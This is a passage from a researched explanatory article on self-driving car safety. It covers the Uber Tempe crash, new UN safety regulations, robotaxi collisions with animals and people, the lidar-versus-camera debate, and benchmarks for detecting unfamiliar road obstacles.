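1. The software predicts the person's path in time, even if it gets the label wrong.
2. If the software recognises the danger late, the car still brakes as hard as is useful.
3. If the software fails, the operator takes over in time.

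Uber's own design contradicted the first two. The third required evidence that operators watched the road. Recordings from the cameras facing them could have been used to check this, and would have shown that at least some operators did not.

Road experience would not have filled the gap. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its crash records from before that night include no collision between a car in self-driving mode and a pedestrian. By the rule of three used for the Felixer, 50,000 independent trips without such a collision would put the upper bound on the rate at about one in 17,000 trips. But few of those trips can have involved someone crossing in front of the car at night, and operators may have prevented some collisions by braking. A safety case would need a count of the relevant encounters and a record of how each one ended.

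UL 4600 would not have applied in 2018 either. UL published the first edition in 2020, and the NTSB noted that the draft focused on finished automated vehicles and was not expected to give comprehensive guidance for testing prototypes. Uber could still have used the method, since a prototype that relies on a human to catch its errors needs at least as careful a safety argument as a finished product.

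### The UN regulation and the gap for test cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules requiring a safety case and a safety management system for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The management system must cover the driving system's whole life. Manufacturers must also use credible tests, including simulation and track testing, and monitor the vehicles after deployment (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*).

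UN Regulation No. 185, the version of these rules for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, was not yet in force in October 2026, although many headlines called the rules "adopted". The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles among those the regulation covers.

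The forum also approved a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, described in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). Countries in the treaty behind it may write it into national law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The United States belongs to that treaty but not to the one behind Regulation No. 185, so No. 26 is the text that matters there. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), calls the two regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

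These requirements would have revealed problems in Uber's organisation as well as its software. At the time of the crash, the company's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The draft global text also required vehicles to record safety-relevant data, but that would have changed little because Uber's car already recorded enough for investigators to reconstruct each label.

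However, vehicle approval mainly concerns models that a manufacturer wants to put into regular use, so national and state rules would probably still have governed an experimental car in Arizona. One voluntary guideline for test cars did exist in 2018. The engineering association SAE had published it in 2015, and it covered training and overseeing operators, choosing test routes and moving gradually to more complex roads.

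The NTSB recommended making some of this compulsory. It asked the federal road safety agency to require and evaluate a safety report from every company testing on public roads. It also asked Arizona to have experts review a company's plan for handling crashes and inattentive operators before granting a permit. Pennsylvania had issued guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash, that called for either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a lone operator in tests above 25 mph. But when the NTSB reported in 2019, companies could still legally test in Pennsylvania without applying for a permit.

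## Robotaxis, animals and people close to the vehicle

Investigators could reconstruct how the software labelled what it detected before the Tempe crash because they had the car's data. When robotaxis (driverless cars that carry passengers) have hit animals, outsiders have mostly had security footage, witnesses and company statements. This evidence shows that the collisions happened, but often not whether the software failed to detect the animal, lost track of it, or detected it and drove on.

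### The cat under the car

KitKat, a tabby who lived in a shop in San Francisco's Mission District, died after a driverless Waymo ran over him shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025. Footage from the shop's security camera shows that he was under the car for about 25 seconds before it drove off, according to Mission Local (2025). Two witnesses said he had sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before that. Waymo had first said that he "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

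The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes what happened in between. A woman crouched in front of the car and tried to lure KitKat out, but he retreated towards the back. When she moved away, the car drove off and a rear tyre hit him. A Waymo spokeswoman said the car's footage matched these events, and that the company hadn't mentioned the woman because it didn't want to suggest she was to blame. That explains why the first statement left her out, but not the claim about when the cat went under the car.

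Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath, so the car couldn't detect KitKat once he was beneath it. A human driver couldn't have seen him there either. It is unknown whether the car detected him before he went under. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that these cars lack "object permanence" and immediately forget anything that disappears beneath them. She also said they have no memory, which is too broad, since tracking software does keep a history, though it may drop an object that the sensors no longer detect. If the car had tracked KitKat to its bumper, the fault was in driving off when something had gone under it and not come out, but if it never detected him, there was no record of him to keep. Waymo didn't answer Mission Local's request for the onboard video, which might settle the question.

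The woman crouching to look under the car was another sign of a possible problem. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told the Times that the car probably couldn't recognize it as one. The software apparently treated her only as a person to avoid hitting, and it did avoid her.

A developer could add a safeguard that doesn't depend on identifying the object. If anything larger than, say, a shoe goes under a stationary car, the car stays put until its sensors detect the object leaving. But a plastic bag could then strand the car, so it would need a camera underneath or someone to check. The woman suggested that the cars have sensors underneath and a way for bystanders to communicate with them. At the time, a bystander's only official option was to scan a QR code that led to a page of contact details, which is of little use when there are only 25 seconds to act.

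### A dog and a duck

About a month later, a Waymo carrying a family hit a small, unleashed dog in the same city. Waymo confirmed the collision. The father wrote on Reddit that the car kept going and that he couldn't work out how to stop it from the screen, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*. He said he hadn't seen the dog before the impact, Waldron reported for Mission Local. City officials had only an unconfirmed report that the owners had the dog put down, but Waymo's spokeswoman told the Times that the dog had died. None of these accounts establishes whether the car detected the dog or braked.

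More is known about another small dog, which a Waymo killed in May 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had detected the dog, but neither the car nor the safety driver braked. According to Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat*, a Waymo spokesperson said the dog's path made it hard to avoid, and the company called the collision "unavoidable" in its filing with California's motor vehicle department. Since the system detected the dog, the remaining question is why neither the car nor the driver braked, if only to soften the impact.

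On 31 March 2026, a self-driving car that Avride was testing hit and killed a duck near a lake in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026) reports that Avride confirmed a "wildlife collision" and said a safety driver was behind the wheel. A resident said the car had run a stop sign before hitting the duck and didn't slow down or stop afterwards. Avride denied that the car ran the stop sign. The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over and killed* adds that the car was driving itself and that Avride later replayed the scene in simulation.

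Avride's statements to Axios don't establish whether its software detected the duck. The car was already moving, so a blocked view is a less obvious explanation than it was for KitKat, though a duck can step out from behind a parked car. If the resident is right, the human in the driver's seat didn't prevent the collision either. Avride narrowed the car's operating domain by no longer driving on certain streets around the lake. This protects the ducks there, but it doesn't protect a small animal or a child on another street.

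In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation into Avride's driving system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers 16 crashes and doesn't mention the duck. Some of the cars hit other vehicles, and others hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. These crashes are more worrying for people's safety than the duck, because the things the cars hit were presumably larger and easier to detect. All 16 cars had an operator in the driver's seat, but crash reports don't show how often operators prevent crashes.

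### Small bodies and hopping kangaroos

Small animals give sensors little to work with. Suppose a lidar sends out beams 0.1° apart. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams are about 8.7 cm apart, so the number of beams that hit a body is roughly

(height ÷ 8.7 cm) × (width ÷ 8.7 cm)

The table applies this to some rough body sizes. The true numbers would be lower, because bodies don't fill a rectangle.

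| Body at 50 metres | Height × width | Lidar points |
|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 170 × 50 cm | about 110 |
| Adult lying across the road | 25 × 170 cm | about 55 |
| Crawling toddler, from the side | 45 × 60 cm | about 35 |
| Adult lying with feet towards the car | 25 × 50 cm | about 15 |
| Cat, from the side | 25 × 45 cm | about 15 |

At 25 metres, each body would return four times as many points, but a car moving at 45 mph would reach it in little more than a second. On a slow city street, the car has more time, so size alone does less to explain a mistake.

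Animals also move in ways that software may fail to predict. Experts interviewed by Tran and colleagues said that kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, while cassowaries (large flightless birds) tend to follow set paths. A dog's movements depend partly on whether it is on a leash.

In 2017 Volvo's technical manager in Australia told the broadcaster ABC that kangaroos confused the company's animal detection system, which engineers had developed using moose in Sweden. The system used the ground as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo seemed further away in mid-hop and closer when it landed.

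The geometry shows how large this error can be. A camera at height h can estimate the distance to an object from how far below the horizon the object meets the road. If an animal at distance d is actually a height k above the road, the estimate becomes

estimated distance = d × h ÷ (h − k)

With a camera 1.4 metres up and a kangaroo 40 metres away, a hop of 0.6 metres changes the estimate to 40 × 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 70 metres. When the kangaroo lands, the estimate drops back to 40. Software that calculated speed from these positions would get absurd results. (Volvo didn't publish its calculation, so this illustrates the problem and doesn't reconstruct the system.)

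Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so a hop shouldn't cause this error. But Volvo's system already included radar, according to a source that Tran and colleagues cite. Adding a suitable sensor helps only if the software gives its measurements enough weight. The problem came up during development, so it is evidence of distribution shift between Sweden and Australia, not of crashes.

### Grey kittens and the argument over lidar

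On 3 October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He said the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Tesla relies on cameras and doesn't use lidar. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Musk argued in the same week that cameras can see very well in the dark when the AI works from photon counts.

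The argument has some physics behind it. A camera pixel that collects N photons on average has random noise of about √N. If a kitten covers M pixels and its brightness differs from the road's by a fraction c, the ratio of signal to noise is about

c × √(N × M ÷ 2)

Suppose the kitten is 5% brighter than the road and each pixel collects 100 photons. The signal-to-noise ratio for a single pixel is 0.35, which is too low to detect the kitten. If the kitten covers 100 pixels, the ratio rises to 3.5. Imaging engineers often want about 5, which the software could reach by combining two or three frames if the kitten stayed still. So a camera system can in principle detect an animal that a person looking at a single frame would miss.

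The same formula shows why grey kittens are hard to detect. If the contrast halves, the camera needs four times as much light to compensate. At twice the distance, the kitten covers a quarter as many pixels, which halves the ratio. If the kitten moves, the software has to align its position across frames before combining them. Even after detecting a faint patch, the software still has to decide whether it is a kitten or a repair in the tarmac.

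Lidar supplies its own light and detects shape, so it can detect a kitten that is the same colour as the road. Radar also works in the dark and works better than lidar in fog, but it usually gives a coarse picture, and small, soft bodies reflect it weakly. Waymo's newest cars combine 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo argues that camera-only systems stop getting safer too early, even with more data and training.

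Musk has called lidar "a fool's errand", partly because of its cost. That objection is weaker now that the carmaker Rivian puts the price at a few hundred dollars per vehicle. He has also argued that extra sensors can reduce safety, because the software must choose between them when their readings conflict. Uber's discarded tracking history shows that combining sensor data can go wrong, but that is a reason to combine it better. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something solid will have fewer misses and more false alarms than a car with one sensor.

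The case for lidar seems stronger on a dark road, because lidar removes the dependence on contrast that Musk himself names as the main problem. But lidar alone isn't enough. The Waymo that hit KitKat had it, and still had no view of the road under the car. Dolgov and Musk are each defending their own product, and neither company has published animal strikes per mile in a form that allows a fair comparison.

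Tesla's restricted hours are a sensible precaution, but they only reduce how many miles the cars drive at night, the condition that Musk described. In early October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 p.m., so cars that run until 11 p.m. still drive in the dark for more than three hours.

NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance software, called Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Potter reports that the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles. It was still open in early October 2026, and an open investigation isn't a finding that the cars are defective. Because glare and fog differ from a clear night, even a finding of a defect might not settle the question about kittens.

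### Bison on the screen

Tesla cars show the driver a simplified picture of nearby road users. One car's display showed bison as people and dogs. Tran and colleagues found similar cases in online videos, including deer shown as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian.

These pictures may not match the labels that the driving software uses. A display has a limited set of icons, so if it has none for a bison, it may show the nearest available one, even if the driving software represents the animal differently. Tran and colleagues describe a Tesla that steered around a dead animal that never appeared on its display. The driver-assistance software may have reacted to something the display left out, or the car may have changed course for another reason.

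A wrong icon alone is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous error. The evidence is stronger if the video also shows the car failing to react. In two of the videos, Teslas using Full Self-Driving hit stationary deer at night, apparently without detecting them. Successful detections were more common in the sample, but people choose which videos to post, so the sample can't be used to calculate an error rate. An engineer could find out whether the bison icons mattered by examining the car's logs and planned path, or by repeating the encounter with a dummy animal and recording when the car braked.

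### The woman under the Cruise car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent reviewed the crash for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, so the car pulled over. That makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but it was dangerous after the car had run someone over. The woman's legs were still in view of a camera on the left side, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed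 the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

Part of the woman remained visible, so a blocked view doesn't fully explain the failure. The more consequential error was that the car mislabelled the collision, which triggered the wrong response. A safer rule would keep the car still whenever it has hit something and can't tell where it went, until someone has looked. This rule wouldn't require the car to recognise a person. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

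Staying still can also cause harm. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on a teenage passenger's foot as the passenger was getting out, and the car stayed there, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A rule that always keeps the car in place after contact would prolong such an injury. The car needs to let someone quickly check the scene and move the vehicle a short distance. A bystander who can see the person can often make that decision better than a remote worker with a partial view.

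### From 17 to 6 mph in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo says the car braked hard and slowed from 17 to 6 mph before it hit the child (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). The child had minor injuries and walked to the pavement. Waymo called the emergency services, and the car moved to the side of the road and waited for the police.

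In this case the car apparently detected the child soon after they came into view and responded correctly. Braking from 17 to 6 mph cut the car's kinetic energy by almost 90%, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. Waymo also says that, in a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both brake at 8 m/s², that means the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car, which is plausible.

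But the comparison starts from 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time and that there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Over a fixed distance, constant braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. So the highest speed from which the car could have stopped before reaching the child, if it had begun braking at the same spot, is

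√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

On Waymo's figures, driving just over 1 mph slower might have avoided the contact. This calculation assumes equally hard braking and treats the speeds as exact, which they aren't. Still, it suggests that the main question is whether the car should have slowed down before the child appeared. Although better detection can't reveal a child behind an SUV, a planner can allow for the possibility that a child is behind one parked outside a school.

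NHTSA is investigating the collision, including how the car behaved afterwards, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). The speeds and the comparison with a human driver come from Waymo, and NHTSA has not yet reported its findings.

### What a dead cat implies for a crawling child

Whether an animal strike points to a risk for people depends on why it happened. If a car can't detect anything beneath it, a toddler who has crawled fully under it would be as invisible as KitKat was, though a toddler is bigger and more likely to remain partly visible. Getting better at telling cats from children wouldn't help, because the system would have nothing to classify.

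If the cause was size or poor contrast, the lesson applies only partly to people. By the lidar estimate above, a standing adult returns about seven times as many points as a cat, but an adult lying with their feet towards the car returns only about as many as a cat. A car that misses cats at 50 metres might therefore miss that adult too while detecting every standing pedestrian, and tests with standing dummies wouldn't reveal the problem.

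A car may sometimes detect an animal and deliberately not brake. That can be the right decision when a sudden stop would endanger people, and Tran and colleagues note that Germany's ethics code for automated driving requires systems to accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to humans. But a planner that drives on because the most likely label is "dog" could also drive on when the classifier mistakes a child on hands and knees for a dog. Keeping a low threshold for the probability of a person, as in the earlier calculation for the probable deer, guards against this, but only if the classifier passes that probability to the planner.

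Too few strikes are known to estimate how often this happens. Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to the Times, and nobody has a reliable count of the animals that robotaxis nearly hit. Waymo told KTVU that its cars have 11 times fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure is good evidence about ordinary traffic, but it includes few cases, if any, of people lying under a parked car, so the average could be excellent even if the blind spot remained.

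A direct test would be inexpensive. Engineers could place dummies of a crawling toddler and a fallen adult in front of, beside and partly under a stationary car, then command it to drive away. They could repeat the test with a second person crouching nearby, as the woman did for KitKat.

### Do companies have to report hitting an animal?

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. They must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, according to a notice in the Federal Register. According to a filing on omb.report, the monthly rule covers crashes with property damage if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the company's car struck another vehicle or an object.

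None of those conditions mentions animals. A car that runs over a duck is usually the only vehicle involved, but the duck belongs to nobody and may not leave a mark on the car. A pet is legally its owner's property, so killing one could count as property damage. The rule therefore allows a company to report killing a pet cat but not a duck, even if the same detection fault caused both deaths. Waymo reported the 2023 dog strike to a state regulator, but that filing doesn't establish a duty to report every animal strike.

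Public databases don't fill the gap. The AI Incident Database's *Animal life* page lists KitKat and the Austin duck, but not the dog that a Waymo hit in San Francisco between those two deaths. Both entries draw on press reports, so an animal that nobody knew or filmed would probably never appear.

Even mandatory reports can omit important facts. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA described the collision with the woman but not that the car had dragged her, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A useful report of an animal strike would state when the sensors first detected the animal, whether the software kept tracking it, and when the car braked. To limit the burden, a regulator could ask for these details only when the animal was about the size of a cat or larger, or had been underneath the car.

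## Detecting obstacles that belong to no trained category

Many researchers train driving models on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs from European cities. Its standard 19 categories include roads, cars and people but no animals, so a model trained only on Cityscapes has to put a cow in one of those categories. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading model of the time labelled "person" with high confidence.

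These models perform segmentation, assigning a category to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. If a model mistakes a tiger for a person, the car might at least brake. It would be worse if the model labelled the pixels of a cow lying in the lane "road", because the car would not detect the cow at all. Researchers have tried to prevent this by having the software flag anything that fits none of its categories, or by having it map solid objects without naming them.

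### Test images with animals, toys and lost tyres

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) introduced RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 internet photographs of unexpected things on or near roads, such as rocks and lost tyres. Half of the photographs show animals, according to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025). *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left the set out of its main experiments because it is so small.

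Fishyscapes gets more images by pasting objects into Cityscapes scenes. This part of the benchmark has 1,000 hidden test images, and six of its 12 pasted categories are animals (birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep). A network might learn to detect the editing instead of the object, so Fishyscapes also has 275 real test photographs from an older collection called Lost and Found. Most of these show very small objects on the road.

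*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark with two tracks. The anomaly track contains 100 real images with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object. Animals are the only unfamiliar objects in 59 images, and another seven show both animals and unusual vehicles. The obstacle track contains 327 photographs of things the researchers put on roads, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. In this track, the software only has to separate drivable road from everything on it.

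The original Lost and Found dataset included children, but not adults, among its unexpected objects. Blum et al. and Chan et al. both removed the images of children because Cityscapes already has a category for people. This is reasonable for a test of unfamiliar objects, but it means that a high score doesn't show whether a system would detect a child, or an adult whose costume prevents the system from classifying them as a person.

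### Why a model can be confident about a cow

Suppose a model can label each pixel only as road, car or person. For one pixel of a cow lying in the lane, its raw scores for those classes are 4, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the model labels the pixel as road with high confidence.

The simplest warning sign is a low probability for the top category:

anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

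The cow's anomaly score is 0.04, out of a maximum of 0.67 for three categories, so it raises no alarm. A pixel of real road might have raw scores of 9, 5 and 5. The gaps between these scores are the same as for the cow, so softmax gives the same three probabilities, and this anomaly score can't distinguish the cow from road.

The energy score uses the size of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

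energy = −ln(sum of exp(score) over all categories)

This gives about −4 for the cow and −9 for the road. Higher energy means the input is less familiar, so a threshold of −6 would flag the cow but not the road. But the method depends on unfamiliar things getting low raw scores, so a cow with scores of 9, 5 and 5 would still pass as road.

### Training on foreign objects

A developer can also train the model to be unsure about things outside its categories. The "maximised entropy" method retrains a street-scene model on a mixture of its usual images and foreign photographs:

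total loss = (1 − λ) × error on street scenes + λ × penalty for confidence on foreign photographs

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the foreign photographs count. The penalty is smallest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the categories. Entropy measures that spread:

entropy = −sum of p × ln(p) over all categories

For the cow above, the entropy is 0.18. If retraining changed its raw scores to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the entropy would be 1.09, almost the maximum of 1.10 for three categories. The model would still rank "road" highest, but the software could flag the pixel.

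The researchers took the foreign photographs from COCO, a general collection of everyday pictures, and excluded any image that contained a Cityscapes category. Other developers cut objects out of COCO images and paste them into street scenes. COCO contains plenty of cows, dogs and horses, so animals that count as unfamiliar in the tests may be familiar to these models as examples of "something else". This is fine if the aim is to detect cows, but it makes a good test result weaker evidence that the model would detect something its developers never thought of.

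### Redrawing the expected scene

The method of Lis and colleagues doesn't need foreign objects. It has three steps:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. A second network draws a street scene from those labels alone.
3. A third network compares the drawing with the photograph and marks the differences that matter.

If the first network labelled the cow "road", the drawing shows empty road where the cow is lying, and the third network should mark the difference. The researchers trained that network on ordinary street scenes in which they had randomly swapped the labels of some known objects. A car relabelled as vegetation, for example, comes out as a bush in the drawing, and the network learns to mark the difference.

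A more recent approach models familiar things directly. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, start with a large pretrained vision network that describes each patch of an image as a list of numbers, z. Their method learns how likely each z is within each known category y, then calculates

p(z) = sum of p(z | y) × P(y) over all known categories

A patch with a low p(z) doesn't look much like anything in the training data. Another pretrained model then groups neighbouring patches into whole objects, so one noisy patch has less influence.

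### How much the scores have improved

Benchmarks usually report two measures, both of which count pixels. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold for flagging a pixel changes, and a perfect score is 100. Random guessing would score about 14 on the anomaly track and 0.3 on the obstacle track, because those are the percentages of scored pixels that belong to the objects. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of ordinary pixels that the software flags when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unfamiliar pixels.

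The table shows results on *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Chan and colleagues tested the first three methods. The other figures come from Delić and colleagues and from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), whose method trains on pasted objects. Both 2026 papers use the earlier methods UNO and UEM for comparison.

| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false alarms | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false alarms |
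|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% |
| Redrawing the scene (2019) | 52.3 | 25.9% | 37.2 | 4.7% |
| Maximised entropy (2021) | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0% | 93.2 | 0.2% |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 | 4.7% | 94.4 | 0.1% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |
| SAFe (2026) | 95.9 | 4.1% | 95.5 | 0.04% |

Most of the improvement came before 2025. The anomaly track has only 100 images, so the 0.3-point difference between UNO and LARAD could easily be due to chance. The two 2026 papers also report different false-alarm rates on the anomaly track for RbA, a 2023 method. One gives 11.6% and the other 4.6%. PEBAL, a 2022 method that used energy as a training signal, did poorly, scoring 49.1 on the anomaly track and only 5.0 on the obstacle track.

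Animals seem to be among the easier unfamiliar objects to detect, at least for a model trained on COCO. On the images with only animals, the maximised entropy method had an average precision of 92.2, against 79.0 for unusual vehicles and 51.6 for other objects such as cones and tents. The 2026 papers give only combined scores.

The near-perfect scores don't carry over to every benchmark. ISSU, a larger collection from 2025, also tests for anomalies anywhere in the scene. On the static part of that test, SAFe's average precision was 58.8 after training on ISSU's own images and 32.1 after training on Cityscapes.

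### From false detections to needless braking

Ordinary road covers about 300 times as many pixels as the obstacles do, so even at a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, only about 27% of the pixels that the software flags belong to an obstacle. At SAFe's rate of 0.04%, about 88% do.

A car reacts to whole objects, so Chan and colleagues also counted flagged patches. They treated a patch as false if no more than a quarter of it lay on an obstacle. At the threshold that best balanced per-pixel precision and recall, maximised entropy produced 151 false patches in the 327 obstacle images, or 0.46 per image. It also missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, meaning the flagged area didn't overlap them enough to count as detected.

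A car driving at 50 km/h passes 1,000 stretches of 50 metres in an hour. If each stretch counts as one new image, with 0.46 false patches per image, a car that braked for every false patch would brake needlessly about 460 times an hour. SAFe's false-alarm rate per pixel is one-twentieth of the 2021 method's. If false patches fell by the same factor, which nobody has shown, the car would still brake needlessly about 23 times an hour.

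This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary driving. The benchmark includes many difficult surfaces, such as cracked roads and wet asphalt with leaves, and a real car could ignore patches that vanish in the next frame or lie outside its path. But those filters would still have to remove more than 99% of the 23 an hour to leave only one needless reaction in ten hours.

As *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes, the usual scoring for the obstacle track also ignores everything away from the road and pavement, such as buildings and vegetation. The anomaly track, by contrast, scores most of the image. A false alarm on a hedge may not matter much to a car that only checks its own lane, but it matters more if the car slows down for anything at the roadside that might step out.

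### Naming obstacles in free text

A developer can add "cow" to the list of a model that accepts free-text categories without collecting new training images. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* uses CLIP in this way for road scenes. Its model produces a labelled map, so the user doesn't have to choose an anomaly threshold. But the model picks the nearest name on its list, so somebody has to add "cow" or "mattress" beforehand.

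Language-based features can also help a detector find an object without naming it. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds such features to an existing detector and tests it on the real Fishyscapes photographs. Average precision rose from 46.0 to 69.5, but false alarms at 95% detection also rose, from 4.4% to 8.4%. The detector ranked most obstacles better but raised more false alarms when set to catch the hardest ones, which are a safety concern.

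SAFe uses text to remove false alarms. It prompts a segmentation model to find "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", then gives those areas the lowest anomaly score in the image. On the same kind of Fishyscapes photographs, this step raised average precision from 77.2 to 81.3, but it also raised the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 6.7% to 11.0%. The segmentation model probably included some small obstacles in the "road" area, so SAFe erased the warnings about them, which would bring back the error that anomaly detection was supposed to fix.

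SAFe is also far too slow for driving. It takes 7.7 seconds to process an image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time. The text-guided model and the grouping of patches take up three-quarters of the time, but even without them the car would travel about 27 metres. LARAD, which uses a single network, takes 0.07 seconds on a different graphics card, during which the car would travel about 1 metre.

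Some vision-language models describe a whole scene in sentences. Such a model might identify the brown shape ahead as an empty cardboard box that the car can safely go round. It can also be wrong, as were the home cameras that reported people as bears. Braking should never depend on the description, so a sensible design would let a fast detector slow the car down first and use the slower model only to decide what to do next.

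### Mapping occupied space without names

An occupancy map avoids categories altogether. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each cell contains something solid. If a lidar beam ends in a cell, the cell is probably occupied, and if the beam passes through, the cell is probably empty. Each reading changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × p ÷ (1 − p)

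Here p is the probability, based on one reading alone, that a cell is occupied. Suppose a cell starts at even odds and three consecutive beams end there, each with a p of 0.7. The odds become (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If a fourth beam passes through, with a p of 0.3, the probability drops to 84%. The map doesn't use category labels, so the car can brake for the cell whether it contains a cow, a crouching person or a fallen wardrobe.

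With lidar, detecting that something is in the way is often easier than detecting that it is unfamiliar. *ReinSeg* (2026) looks for unfamiliar objects in a test set of 1,960 lidar scans. An average scan has about 99,000 points, and only 45 of them belong to an unfamiliar object. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary points would produce about 990 false points per scan. An occupancy map doesn't need to separate a mattress from the wall behind it, because the car shouldn't hit either.

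Steam, heavy rain or a floating plastic bag can fill a cell of the map without being dangerous. The road also reflects lidar beams, so the software needs some rule for ignoring the ground. If it ignores everything below 20 cm, an adult lying down, who is perhaps 25 cm high, has only 5 cm left to detect. At 50 metres, the lidar in the earlier estimate has 8.7 cm between rows of beams and could miss that strip. At 25 metres, at least one row should hit it.

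Grid cells that no sensor beam can reach stay at even odds of being occupied. A planner that treats them as empty ignores a child who could be behind a parked SUV, but if it treats them all as occupied, the car can hardly move through a city. Slowing down near them is a reasonable compromise.

The map must also record movement, or the car could repeat the Uber software's mistake of assuming that an unidentified object will stay still. When the map comes from cameras instead of lidar, a network has to estimate the distances. The network doesn't have to recognize a kangaroo, but it may still misjudge the distance to one that is hopping and place it in the wrong cell of the map.

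### Small objects, bad weather and familiar things in odd places

Small and distant obstacles are the most persistent weakness. On the real Fishyscapes photographs, LARAD's false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 11.6%, compared with 0.07% on the obstacle track. Mu and colleagues say that their method relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated objects. Chan and colleagues also ran the 2021 methods on a separate collection of small obstacles, whose camera images are deliberately dim and blurry. Every method missed more than 1,000 of the 1,203 objects. The collection was designed for cameras and lidar together, so the results support adding lidar as much as they count against the methods.

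Weather and road surface matter nearly as much. Maximised entropy had an average precision of 98.6 on gravel and 96.9 on dark asphalt after rain, but only 43.2 on a wet road reflecting the sun, 41.0 at night and 30.5 in a snowstorm. Newer methods may do better, but good scores on one dataset don't guarantee it. On ISSU's static obstacle images, UNO had a false-alarm rate of 1.2% after training on ISSU's own images and 90.8% after training on Cityscapes. SAFe's rate rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%, probably because it relies on a network pretrained on a much wider range of pictures.

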